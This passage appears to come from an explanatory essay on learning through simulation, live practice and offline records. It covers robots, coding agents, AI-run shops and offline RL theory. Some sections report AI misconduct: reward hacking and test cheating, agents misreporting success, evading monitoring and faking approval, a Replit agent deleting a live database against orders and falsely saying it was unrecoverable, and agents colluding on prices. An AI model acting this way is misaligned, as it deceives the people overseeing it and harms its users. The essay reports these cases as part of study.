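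The corrections were specific to that track, drone and set of sensors. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it had no training in recovering from a crash. It lost ten races, four because it collided with the opponent and four because it hit a gate. The human pilots, who had a week to practise on the track, could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked.

On its first real flights, the drone was also at risk from errors in the original simulator. That risk is acceptable when a crash would destroy only the drone. The method minimizes real-world mistakes but can't rule them out.

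A single correction may not be enough either, because further training changes the policy, and the new policy may take the robot into situations that the real recordings don't cover. *Physical AI* describes a method called SimOpt, in which engineers run the current policy on the robot, adjust the range of simulated conditions to match what happened, retrain the policy and repeat. Real robots learned to open a drawer and to fit a swinging peg into a hole this way, but every round required more real practice.

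Engineers can also train a policy directly on a mixture of simulated and real examples. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which a robot learned to push an object across a table. When the robot had few real examples, adding simulated ones multiplied its success rate by two to seven. The improvement then levelled off unless the engineers also collected more real examples. Extra hours in a ground trainer likewise saved Povenmire and Roscoe's student pilots less and less flying time.

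### Simulators learned from video

Conventional simulators run on rules written by people, and nobody can write good rules for everything a robot touches. A newer kind of simulator is a video model that learns from recordings instead. It takes the last few camera images and the robot's next action, and predicts the next image. Repeating this produces a predicted video of what would happen if the robot carried out a series of actions.

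Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built such simulators for tasks that included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording 600 short episodes in which the robot played with the objects. People then used the simulator like a video game, steering an imaginary robot through 100 successful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained policies to imitate these and compared them with policies that had learned from 100 real demonstrations:

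| Type of policy | Average score after simulated demonstrations | Average score after real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The first two types did about equally well either way, but π0.5 did clearly better with real demonstrations. The averages cover four real tasks and one in a conventional simulator, and the result for each real task comes from only ten trials.

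The simulator didn't reduce the amount of real practice in this experiment, since it took 600 real episodes of play to replace 100 real demonstrations. It could do so later, because people can keep making demonstrations in it without the robot. Play is also easier to collect than demonstrations because it doesn't have to succeed. Blocks and rope can survive a robot's clumsy play, but a carmaker can't collect crashes this way, even with a safety driver on board.

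Results from VLAW, another system in *Physical AI*, suggest that a learned simulator can make each real attempt more useful for training. Its engineers used a robot's real attempts to improve a video simulator, then trained the policy on attempts generated in the simulator. The robot succeeded 11.6% more often than when they trained the policy directly on the successful real attempts.

Learned simulators tend to predict that actions will succeed, because most of the recordings they are trained on show a robot doing a task correctly. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites research in which published video models often predicted success for actions that had failed in reality. This matters for safety because a policy that practises in such a simulator gets little warning of its own mistakes. Recordings of play help because they include slips and collisions, but these must first happen on a real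 robot.

Realistic-looking video is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models by comparing 324,000 generated clips with real robot runs. The models that evaluated policies most accurately were those whose predictions kept following the robot's actions over a long run, and realistic-looking images mattered less.

### How closely simulators matched real robots in 2026

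Hickok tested five robot-control systems on a 3D-printed arm, whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and on a simulated copy of it. Four were policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each system attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects on both the real and simulated arms, with tasks such as putting an object in a bin or between two others.

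| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

All five systems did better in simulation than on real machines, but they ranked in the same order in both. An engineer could therefore have used the simulator to choose the best system, though not to predict how often it would fail. The best system failed in 16% of the simulated trials and 36% of the real ones. If a failure could hurt someone, that difference would matter more than the ranking.

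Even the agreement on ranking is less certain than it looks. On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded eight times and MolmoAct2 seven, so one more failure by π0.5 would have produced a tie. Hickok also cites a study of five other policies whose ranking in an earlier simulator, SIMPLER, was quite different from their ranking in 1,115 real trials.

Much of the gap between simulated and real results in Hickok's bin tasks came from the bin's weight. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so it was easier to knock, and a trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated trials and three of nine real ones.

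The X2Real engineers worked in the opposite direction, training a policy only on real demonstrations and then running it in a simulated copy of the real workspace. Across five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. When the engineers added three tasks that needed precision, the correlation fell to 0.74. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones.

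The recordings show why. In one general task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try. In the recording of a simulated success, it needed about ten tries, and similar retries occurred in nearly every simulated trial. The simulator was inaccurate for this task too, but the robot could keep trying until it succeeded. With the glasses, a bad first attempt could fold the legs, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses.

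A robot can score well despite a large simulator error as long as it can try again. The error shows up when the first mistake can't be undone, which is also when a real mistake is most likely to be harmful.

Simulated trials can still reduce the number of real ones. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, a statistical method in which engineers run a small set of trials both in simulation and on real robots, measure the simulator's error and use it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. Engineers needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials to estimate real performance with the same precision.

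### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Engineers now routinely train walking policies in simulation and use them on real robots without further training. The floor stays still, as Lee pointed out, so most of the uncertainty is about the robot's own body and motors, which engineers can measure. They can describe the ground with a few numbers, such as its slope and friction, and vary those during training. A robot that puts a foot slightly wrong can also often correct itself on the next step.

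Handling a slippery object leaves less room for error. To lift a 300-gram glass, a two-fingered gripper has to squeeze with about 2.9 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5. If the glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.4, it needs about 3.7 newtons. A policy that has learned to squeeze with 3.3 newtons will hold the dry glass every time in simulation but drop the wet one in reality. Squeezing much harder would be safer with a metal cup, but it could break the glass.

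Soft objects are also hard to simulate. A few numbers can describe the position of a rigid block, but a rope can bend anywhere along its length, and its next movement depends on its current shape. A robot could use touch to detect some of what it can't see, but touch sensors are hard to simulate too, because many of them measure how a soft pad deforms.

Policies transfer better when success depends mainly on shape and position. Hickok cites MolmoB0T, a system trained without any real demonstrations, which succeeded in 79.2% of real attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Results on similar tasks vary widely, though. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials of lifting, placing and opening a drawer.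 Another type of policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The 2026 comparisons mostly leave out soft objects, which are the hardest to simulate. Hickok's benchmark contains only rigid objects, and the X2Real engineers chose eight tasks that mainly involve them. The gap between simulation and reality could be much larger for cloth, food or living tissue.

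### The real data behind "zero-shot" transfer

Robotics researchers often call a transfer *zero-shot*, which, according to *Physical AI*, usually means only that nobody trained the policy further on the robot in question. The engineers may still have used real data to measure the robot, copy the room, train the vision system or choose which version of the policy to use.

In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) report zero-shot success rates of 83% for picking up objects and 81% for opening doors and drawers, in places the robot had never been. The policies learned from 20,365 real demonstrations, about 23 hours' worth, which people recorded with a hand-held gripper in 424 places. Cui and colleagues used a simulator to find the policies' weaknesses and compare versions, but not for training.

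Hickok claims more carefully that the five systems had no real data "from our setup". Galaxea 0.5 had already been trained on a large collection of robot data before Hickok trained it further. The version of MolmoAct2 in the comparison had already been trained on about 38,000 recordings from the same family of arms. The simulated copies of the objects on the table were made from photographs of the real ones, and Hickok adjusted the copies' physical properties to match.

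Nobody had to get hurt to collect this real-world data. People can demonstrate a task with a hand-held gripper, and engineers can weigh a bin. The robot results are good evidence that simulator practice and careful measurement can replace many of a learner's own mistakes, but weak evidence that it can learn without any real-world data.

Engineers discover some omissions from a simulator only after the robot starts work. *Physical AI* gives the imaginary example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site they grasp the handle correctly but the drawer sticks, while the simulated drawer opens easily. The engineers pull the real drawer with a gripper that measures force and find a catch and a soft-close damper that are missing from the simulator. They add both, retrain the policy and test it on other drawers. They learn about the damper from a real failure, which is harmless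 only because the drawer stays shut.

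## Software agents: practice environments and live use

Software is easier to copy for practice than physical objects are, because a second installation of a program behaves like the first. To simulate a sticking drawer, engineers must first find out why it sticks. An *agent* here means a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to finish a task. When the task involves only software, the agent can practise on something almost identical to the real thing, but most paid work also involves people, who can't be copied in this way.

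### How agents practise

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout. Engineers put a copy of the shop's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer they can wipe and restore. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it ends the attempt. Automatic tests then determine its reward, say 1 if the checkout works and 0 if it doesn't.

The agent makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and two succeed. The training software adjusts the language model so that the choices in those two attempts become slightly more likely and the choices in the other six slightly less likely. This process repeats over thousands of tasks. If an attempt erases the whole disk, the only loss is a few minutes of computing.

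Engineers build working imitations of shops or booking sites on their own machines, where agents can practice web tasks. If an agent places a mistaken order there, nothing is delivered. The imitations usually leave out difficulties of the real web, such as sudden redesigns and checks meant to block bots.

Another language model can simulate the parts of an environment for which there is no software to copy. *Vending-Bench* (2025) simulates a small vending business this way. The agent sends emails and does research itself, but it has to ask a second agent to do any physical task.

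The user is the hardest part of a software agent's practice environment to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent. It reports that coding is much easier to simulate than robotics, but that the computer is far easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that plays the user makes mistakes, so the agent learns to please a user who differs slightly from a real one.

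In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that the practice environment must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible because the model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake one. An agent that can tell the difference might learn to behave differently in practice than in real work.

### When practice and reality have the same judge

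Mathematics avoids these problems if the proofs are formal, meaning written in a language that software can check step by step. The same checker supplies the reward during training, as it did for AlphaProof, and decides whether a proof is valid in real use. Lee called the sim-to-real gap in mathematics tiny, and for formal proofs the checking leaves no gap.

A checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended conjecture, because the checker can't detect a mistake there. Apart from that, formal proof is a clear case of a skill that a program can learn and use without harmful errors. Few other tasks have an automatic check that a learner can run millions of times at almost no cost.

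### A simulated shop and real ones

A vending business is small enough to simulate and cheap enough to run for real, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has done both.

In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Sales depend on factors such as price, season, weather and the day of the week. The score is the final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

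The real version began in 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store there for about a month. The store lost money. Employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Newer models were in use, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic had also given the agent better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

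Nobody retrained the model on the shop's results, so Anthropic's staff did much of the learning from its mistakes and wrote what they learned into the instructions and tools. The models changed at the same time, so the shop's results can't separate the effect of the model changes from the effect of the revised instructions and tools.

The improved shopkeeper still made mistakes that a sales simulation would be unlikely to include. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People caught both errors before they did any damage, and also stocked the shelves and approved every purchase.

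Andon Labs' later experiments gave agents more freedom. In one, Luna, an agent running on Claude, received $100,000 to open and manage a shop in San Francisco. After five months it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the shop sold nothing useful. Luna also kept asking an employee to remove a built-in electrical cover from the floor, having mistaken it for a loose coaster.

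At a café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

Workers in a real shop can lose their jobs, unlike the simulated suppliers and customers in a practice environment. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the two workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on how well Luna runs the shop. Luna still dismissed one employee in August, for reasons that included lateness and charging snacks to the shop's credit card.

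The most recent comparison uses stronger models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an Andon Labs experiment in which three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89, but made no sales.

That result is far below $15,515, but it covers a much shorter period. The simulated profit averaged about $41 a day, which would come to about $130 over 77 hours. Many people would also fail to make a profit from a new business in three days, and Faisal gives no human results for comparison.

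The lack of sales is more informative than the loss. In the simulation, customers walk past the machine and buy if the product and price are right. The online businesses had to find their own customers, and Luna's shop had to offer something that people on a busy street wanted. A model can become very good at buying stock and setting prices in a simulator without practising attracting customers.

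Andon Labs used its experience with the real machines to improve the simulated one, adding suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Earlier agents met these problems while handling real money, so later ones can practise dealing with them at no cost to anyone. Anthropic's staff still concluded that simulations "only get you so far", and gave the variety of unexpected situations as a reason for running a real shop.

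### How practice teaches the wrong lesson

Pilots in American Airlines' wake exercise may have learned to overuse the rudder because the simulator disabled the controls at the wrong moment. Simulator flaws like this are more dangerous in reinforcement learning because training favours whatever behaviour earns the reward, as it does with robots.

Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only ten lists. An agent could write a program that sorts any list, or one that recognises those ten and prints stored answers. Both programs earn a reward of 1. If the cheat is easier to find, training on these tests makes it increasingly common. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that learned to split code into artificially small functions because doing so improved its score on a measure of complexity.

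A score can also be flawed because of what it leaves out. In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run rival machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. In the United States, competitors who agree on prices can go to prison. The simulation tests the models and doesn't train them, but an agent trained to maximise the same bank balance would earn more by fixing prices whenever the others went along.

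Many current models take prohibited shortcuts, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. In the institute's hacking exercises, a model has to find a hidden string of text by an approved route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

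A model that cheats on a faulty test may have learned only that one trick. It would be more worrying if the model had learned to work out what its *grader* (the automatic process that scores it) rewards, and to do that. Such a model could look well behaved as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

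Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, where, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would have broken it more often there. The difference between the columns grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier version to 78 in the later one. In 14 coding tests involving harmless preferences, such as the type of quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

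These models were unfinished, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues explain why the tendency could be hard to remove. If a grader rewards honesty, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will score as well as a model that would be honest without the reward, so training has nothing to correct. The two models would behave differently only when the grader was wrong or absent, as it often is in live use.

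Some models recognise a test of this kind and choose the users' preference because they expect that to score well. A low cheating rate is therefore stronger evidence when the model has no sign that anyone is testing it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. At that rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would meet a severe misreport about once a week. Agents also evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions. Some added code to a project's main version without permission, or claimed approval from a reviewing agent that hadn't given it.

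### Training on live users

Cursor avoids the problem of simulating users by having real users do the grading. It began with Tab, a feature that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or ignore it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

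0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and nobody has to write a rule for when programmers want help.

The method needs fresh data from the current model, since reactions to an older version's suggestions don't show how users would respond to new ones. Each cycle of releasing an updated model, collecting reactions and preparing the next update takes Cursor one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used it as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

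Cursor improves Tab through trial and error in live use. Users put up with the errors, each of which distracts them only for a moment. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can learn from a huge number of very small mistakes. Few activities produce mistakes that are both so minor and so numerous. A surgeon's mistakes, for example, are too serious and too few to learn from in this way.

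Composer edits files and runs commands, so a bad update could do more damage than one to a tool that only suggests code. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and tests it before release, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, perhaps because Composer had already learned most of what it needed from simulated practice, or because users' reactions are too noisy for it to learn much more from them. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy, and each round uses billions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

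Composer also learned to game feedback from its live users. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Later, Composer began asking users to clarify their requests when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes the right response, but nothing in the reward limited how often the agent asked, and it edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the decline and changed the reward.

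Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done. The case of the clarifying questions partly supports this, since a practice environment with the same reward might have shown only a rising score. But staff discovered the problem through monitoring, while the reward based on users' behaviour was encouraging it.

Users can also judge only what they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so an edit that works today but opens a security hole next month still counts as a success. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

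### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. By Lemkin's account, posted online as events unfolded, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

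If the agent had been working in a sandbox, the same command would have erased a copy and left the live records intact. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

It is less certain that practice in a sandbox would have taught the agent not to delete the data. Engineers restore a sandbox after every attempt, so a deletion there has no lasting effect. The agent learns to avoid deletions only if they reduce its reward. If the test only checks whether the finished application runs, an agent that erased every record would still pass as long as the empty database worked. To catch this error, the engineers would have had to include an order to stop work and some data worth protecting in the sandbox, then check that the agent had obeyed the order and left the data intact.

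Engineers can easily add such a test once they know about the error. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Each could become a practice task in which the same mistake harms nobody. But in 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone or hid what it had done, and a catalogue can include only the incidents that somebody discovered.

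## Learning from records without acting

A program that learns from a record causes no new harm. But the people who made the record were treating patients or driving carts, so they had no reason to try the actions a later learner would most need to know about.

### Copying a record and improving on it

The simplest way to use a record is to copy the behavior in it. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to do what the demonstrators usually did in each situation and ignores the results. This works well if the demonstrators were good at the task, but the program also picks up their bad habits. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the results, so it can choose an action that the demonstrators rarely took.

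Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Doctors gave treatment A to 990 of them, and it succeeded in 70% of cases. They gave treatment B to the other ten, and it succeeded in eight. A program that copies the doctors chooses A, while one that picks the treatment with the higher success rate chooses B.

B may be better, but ten cases are weak evidence. A treatment that works only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding in at least eight of ten cases.

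### Why rare actions look too good

The risk of being misled grows with the number of rarely tried options, because the option with the highest average is often just the luckiest. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a good option that always earns half a point and worse ones that earn a full point a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the record contains 20 of the worse options, each tried once, the chance that at least one earned a point is 99.7% (1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>). A program that picks the highest average will therefore almost certainly choose an option with an estimated reward of 1 and a true average of 0.25.

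A larger record doesn't necessarily help. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any record of at least 500 entries, there are problems in which this method loses almost 0.3 points on average, even though the best option makes up more than 90% of the entries.

Errors can also spread when a task has several steps, because in Q-learning one exaggerated score raises the scores of all the moves that lead to it. If a cart acted on an exaggerated score on the real loading dock, it would fall, and the fall would lower the score. A program learning from a fixed log never gets that correction.

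### Caution and its price

The usual remedy is *pessimism*. The program subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer recorded cases, and then picks the highest result. A simple penalty is one divided by the square root of the number of cases:

A: 0.70 − 1/√990 ≈ 0.67

B: 0.80 − 1/√10 ≈ 0.48

The cautious program chooses A. (The penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use has the same form but would be about twice as large here.) If B really works 80% of the time, choosing A means ten fewer successes in every 100 future patients. The program never collects the data that would show this, because it never gives anyone B.

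Adopting a policy learned from a varied record can remove the variety needed to learn a better one. If the hospital's doctors kept giving B to 1% of patients and both success rates stayed the same, the program would switch to B after about 81 cases of B, or 8,100 patients in all. But if the hospital followed the program's current advice for everyone, doctors would stop giving B and the record would stay at ten cases of it.

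Counting cases is also impractical when a program uses a neural network to judge situations it has never seen, so the program needs another way to measure how uncertain each estimate is. In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note that such measures are hard to obtain for neural networks and that existing ones have proved unreliable. They developed a method that doesn't need them, and remark that offline reinforcement learning had not yet been truly successful in practice.

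### Measuring coverage

How much a cautious program can learn depends on the record's coverage. In their 2021 paper, Rashidinejad and colleagues express this as a number:

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) ÷ μ(s, a)

Here d*(s, a) is the share of the best policy's moves that take action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the record's entries that show that action in that situation. C* is the largest ratio of the first to the second, so it measures the worst gap in the record. A value of 1 means the record matches the best policy exactly. If 2% of the cart's moves under the best policy are turns at a certain corner, and only 0.1% of the log's entries show that turn, C* is at least 20. If the log never shows the turn, C* is infinite.

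In the hospital example, C* is about 1.01 if A is the better treatment and 100 if B is. The hospital can't tell which value applies without knowing which treatment is better, which is what it wanted to learn from the record.

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that if C* is finite, a cautious program's results approach those of the best policy as the record grows. For a single decision, the average shortfall is at most roughly proportional to √(C*/N), where N is the number of entries. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many entries, and a record with a C* of 20 may need to be 20 times as large as one with a C* of 1.

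Tasks with many steps need far more data. The guarantee then becomes roughly

shortfall ≤ √(S × C* ÷ ((1 − γ)<sup>5</sup> × N))

where S is the number of situations and γ is the discount. They also proved that no method can reduce the fifth power below a third power in the worst case. If the program has to look ten times as far ahead, it may need between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many entries to achieve the same shortfall.

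The same work shows that copying is the better choice for a single decision when the best option makes up more than half of the record, which means C* is below 2. A program that picks the most common option then quickly becomes almost certain to be right as the record grows. If C* is above 2, copying can fail completely, while the cautious method still improves with more data. Offline reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when people have made good decisions often enough for a program to learn from them, but too rarely for copying to work.

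No method can guarantee finding the best policy if C* is infinite. If the doctors never gave anyone treatment C, for example, the record would look the same whether the treatment cures 90% of patients or 10%. The cautious program can still do about as well as the best treatment the record covers.

### When good coverage is not enough

A robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a program has to estimate the value of new situations from similar ones. Engineers choose a *function class*, a family of formulas or networks for making these estimates, and training selects one member. One might expect a program to learn well if the record covers every situation it could reach and the function class includes the correct answer.

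Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that these two conditions are not enough. Their example has only two actions and two candidate functions, and one of the functions gives the correct values for any policy. The record covers everything that any policy could reach, with a ratio of at most 16. Even so, the number of entries that any method needs to choose between the two candidates grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations. With 10<sup>18</sup> situations, that is on the order of a million entries.

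The cause is *over-coverage*, where the record also includes situations that no policy could ever reach, and these create misleading patterns. With so many situations and only isolated entries, the program can't work out which situations lead to which. It could if it were able to start from the recorded situations, act and observe what followed. Earlier research showed that the same two conditions are sufficient with this kind of access, whether to a simulator or to the real task.

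A second theorem covers records that people or programs made while carrying out the task, so every situation in them is reachable. The number of entries must still grow either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the task. Both theorems describe worst cases. Some methods have guarantees under a stricter condition on the function class, but adding a single function to the class can break that condition.

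Coverage also matters when a program learns by acting. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn efficiently this way if a record with good coverage of every policy could exist, even if the program doesn't have that record. Their proof assumes the stricter condition on functions. The same doesn't hold if the record could cover only the best policy. A program may therefore be able to learn from a record of experts in a task where starting from nothing would take a huge number of attempts.

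### One decision or many

Hospitals and carmakers often can't let a program experiment freely, but they could approve a fixed plan for collecting data, follow it, and train a program on the results. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares how much data this approach needs with how much a program needs if it adjusts its choices as results come in. The amounts are about the same for a single decision, such as choosing one of two pills, but the fixed plan can require vastly more data for a long series of decisions.

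Suppose the delivery cart has to climb a ramp of ten squares. On each square, one of its four moves is right and the other three end the trip in a crash. Nobody knows the right moves, so the approved plan is to choose moves at random. On average, one trip in 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, will reach the top.

A cart that learns as it goes can try each move on the first square until it finds the right one, then do the same on the next. It makes at most three mistakes per square, so it reaches the top after no more than 30 crashes.

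Xiao and colleagues proved that even with the best fixed plan, the number of trips needed in the worst case is at least proportional to

A<sup>min(S − 1, H)</sup> ÷ ε²

where A is the number of actions, S the number of situations, H the number of moves in a trip and ε the shortfall that the engineers will accept. On the ramp, A is 4 and the exponent is 10. Starting from a policy that is already nearly as good as the best one doesn't remove the problem.

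A rule against experimenting can therefore cause more harm if someone has to create the record specially, since almost all of the million random trips would end in a crash. Using an existing record causes no new crashes, and such records are rarely random. A log of experienced drivers would contain many successful climbs, and a program could learn to climb the ramp from a handful of them.

Xiao and colleagues found that promising results for offline methods almost always came from data collected by a slightly randomised version of a nearly optimal policy. They warn that researchers may have relied too much on such data. Real records may be much less helpful.

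### Two programs with the same experience

The programs in these theorems fail because they have too little information, but a program can also fail with information that was enough for another program. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of programs to play Atari video games using a neural-network version of Q-learning. In each pair, the active program chose the moves during training. The passive program had the same design and learned from the same examples in the same order, but never chose a move.

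The active programs learned to play, while the passive ones generally did much worse. Across 57 games, the active and passive programs disagreed about the best move in more than 75% of situations on average. They gave similar scores to the moves the active program usually made, but their scores differed more for other moves, which were rare in the data. In about 12 of the games, the passive program greatly overestimated some moves, and this got worse as training continued.

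In a harder test, the passive program began as an exact copy of a trained active program. The active program then stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive program trained on the active program's moves. The passive program soon played worse in all but the easiest games. Extra training on the same data also made passive programs worse.

Passive programs did better, relative to active ones, when the active program made more random moves, because the data they learned from then showed what happened after poor choices. Passive programs also did fairly well at Pong. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that this is because a player can recover from many wrong moves in Pong.

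They then let the passive program play as well and added that experience to its training data. When 10 to 20% of the data came from its own play, the gap between the programs shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. By playing, the program saw what happened when it acted on its mistaken scores.

These percentages describe what the program studied, so they don't show how little play would have been enough. Ostrovski and colleagues left a full investigation to later work. They also used ordinary Q-learning, without the pessimism that offline methods add to prevent this kind of failure. The experiment is good evidence that some live practice corrects errors that more study doesn't, but a hospital can't use it to calculate how many patients a program would need to treat.

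Engineers can get more from a small amount of live data by using it to improve the simulator or other setting in which a system practices. VLAW, for example, used a robot's real attempts to correct a video simulator.

### The kittens in the carousel

Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their experiment on one that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the drop, but the passive ones showed no sign that they could.

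In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens were simply too inhibited to move normally. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the carousel carried it. The kittens later succeeded on the cliff with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, a difference that general inhibition can't explain.

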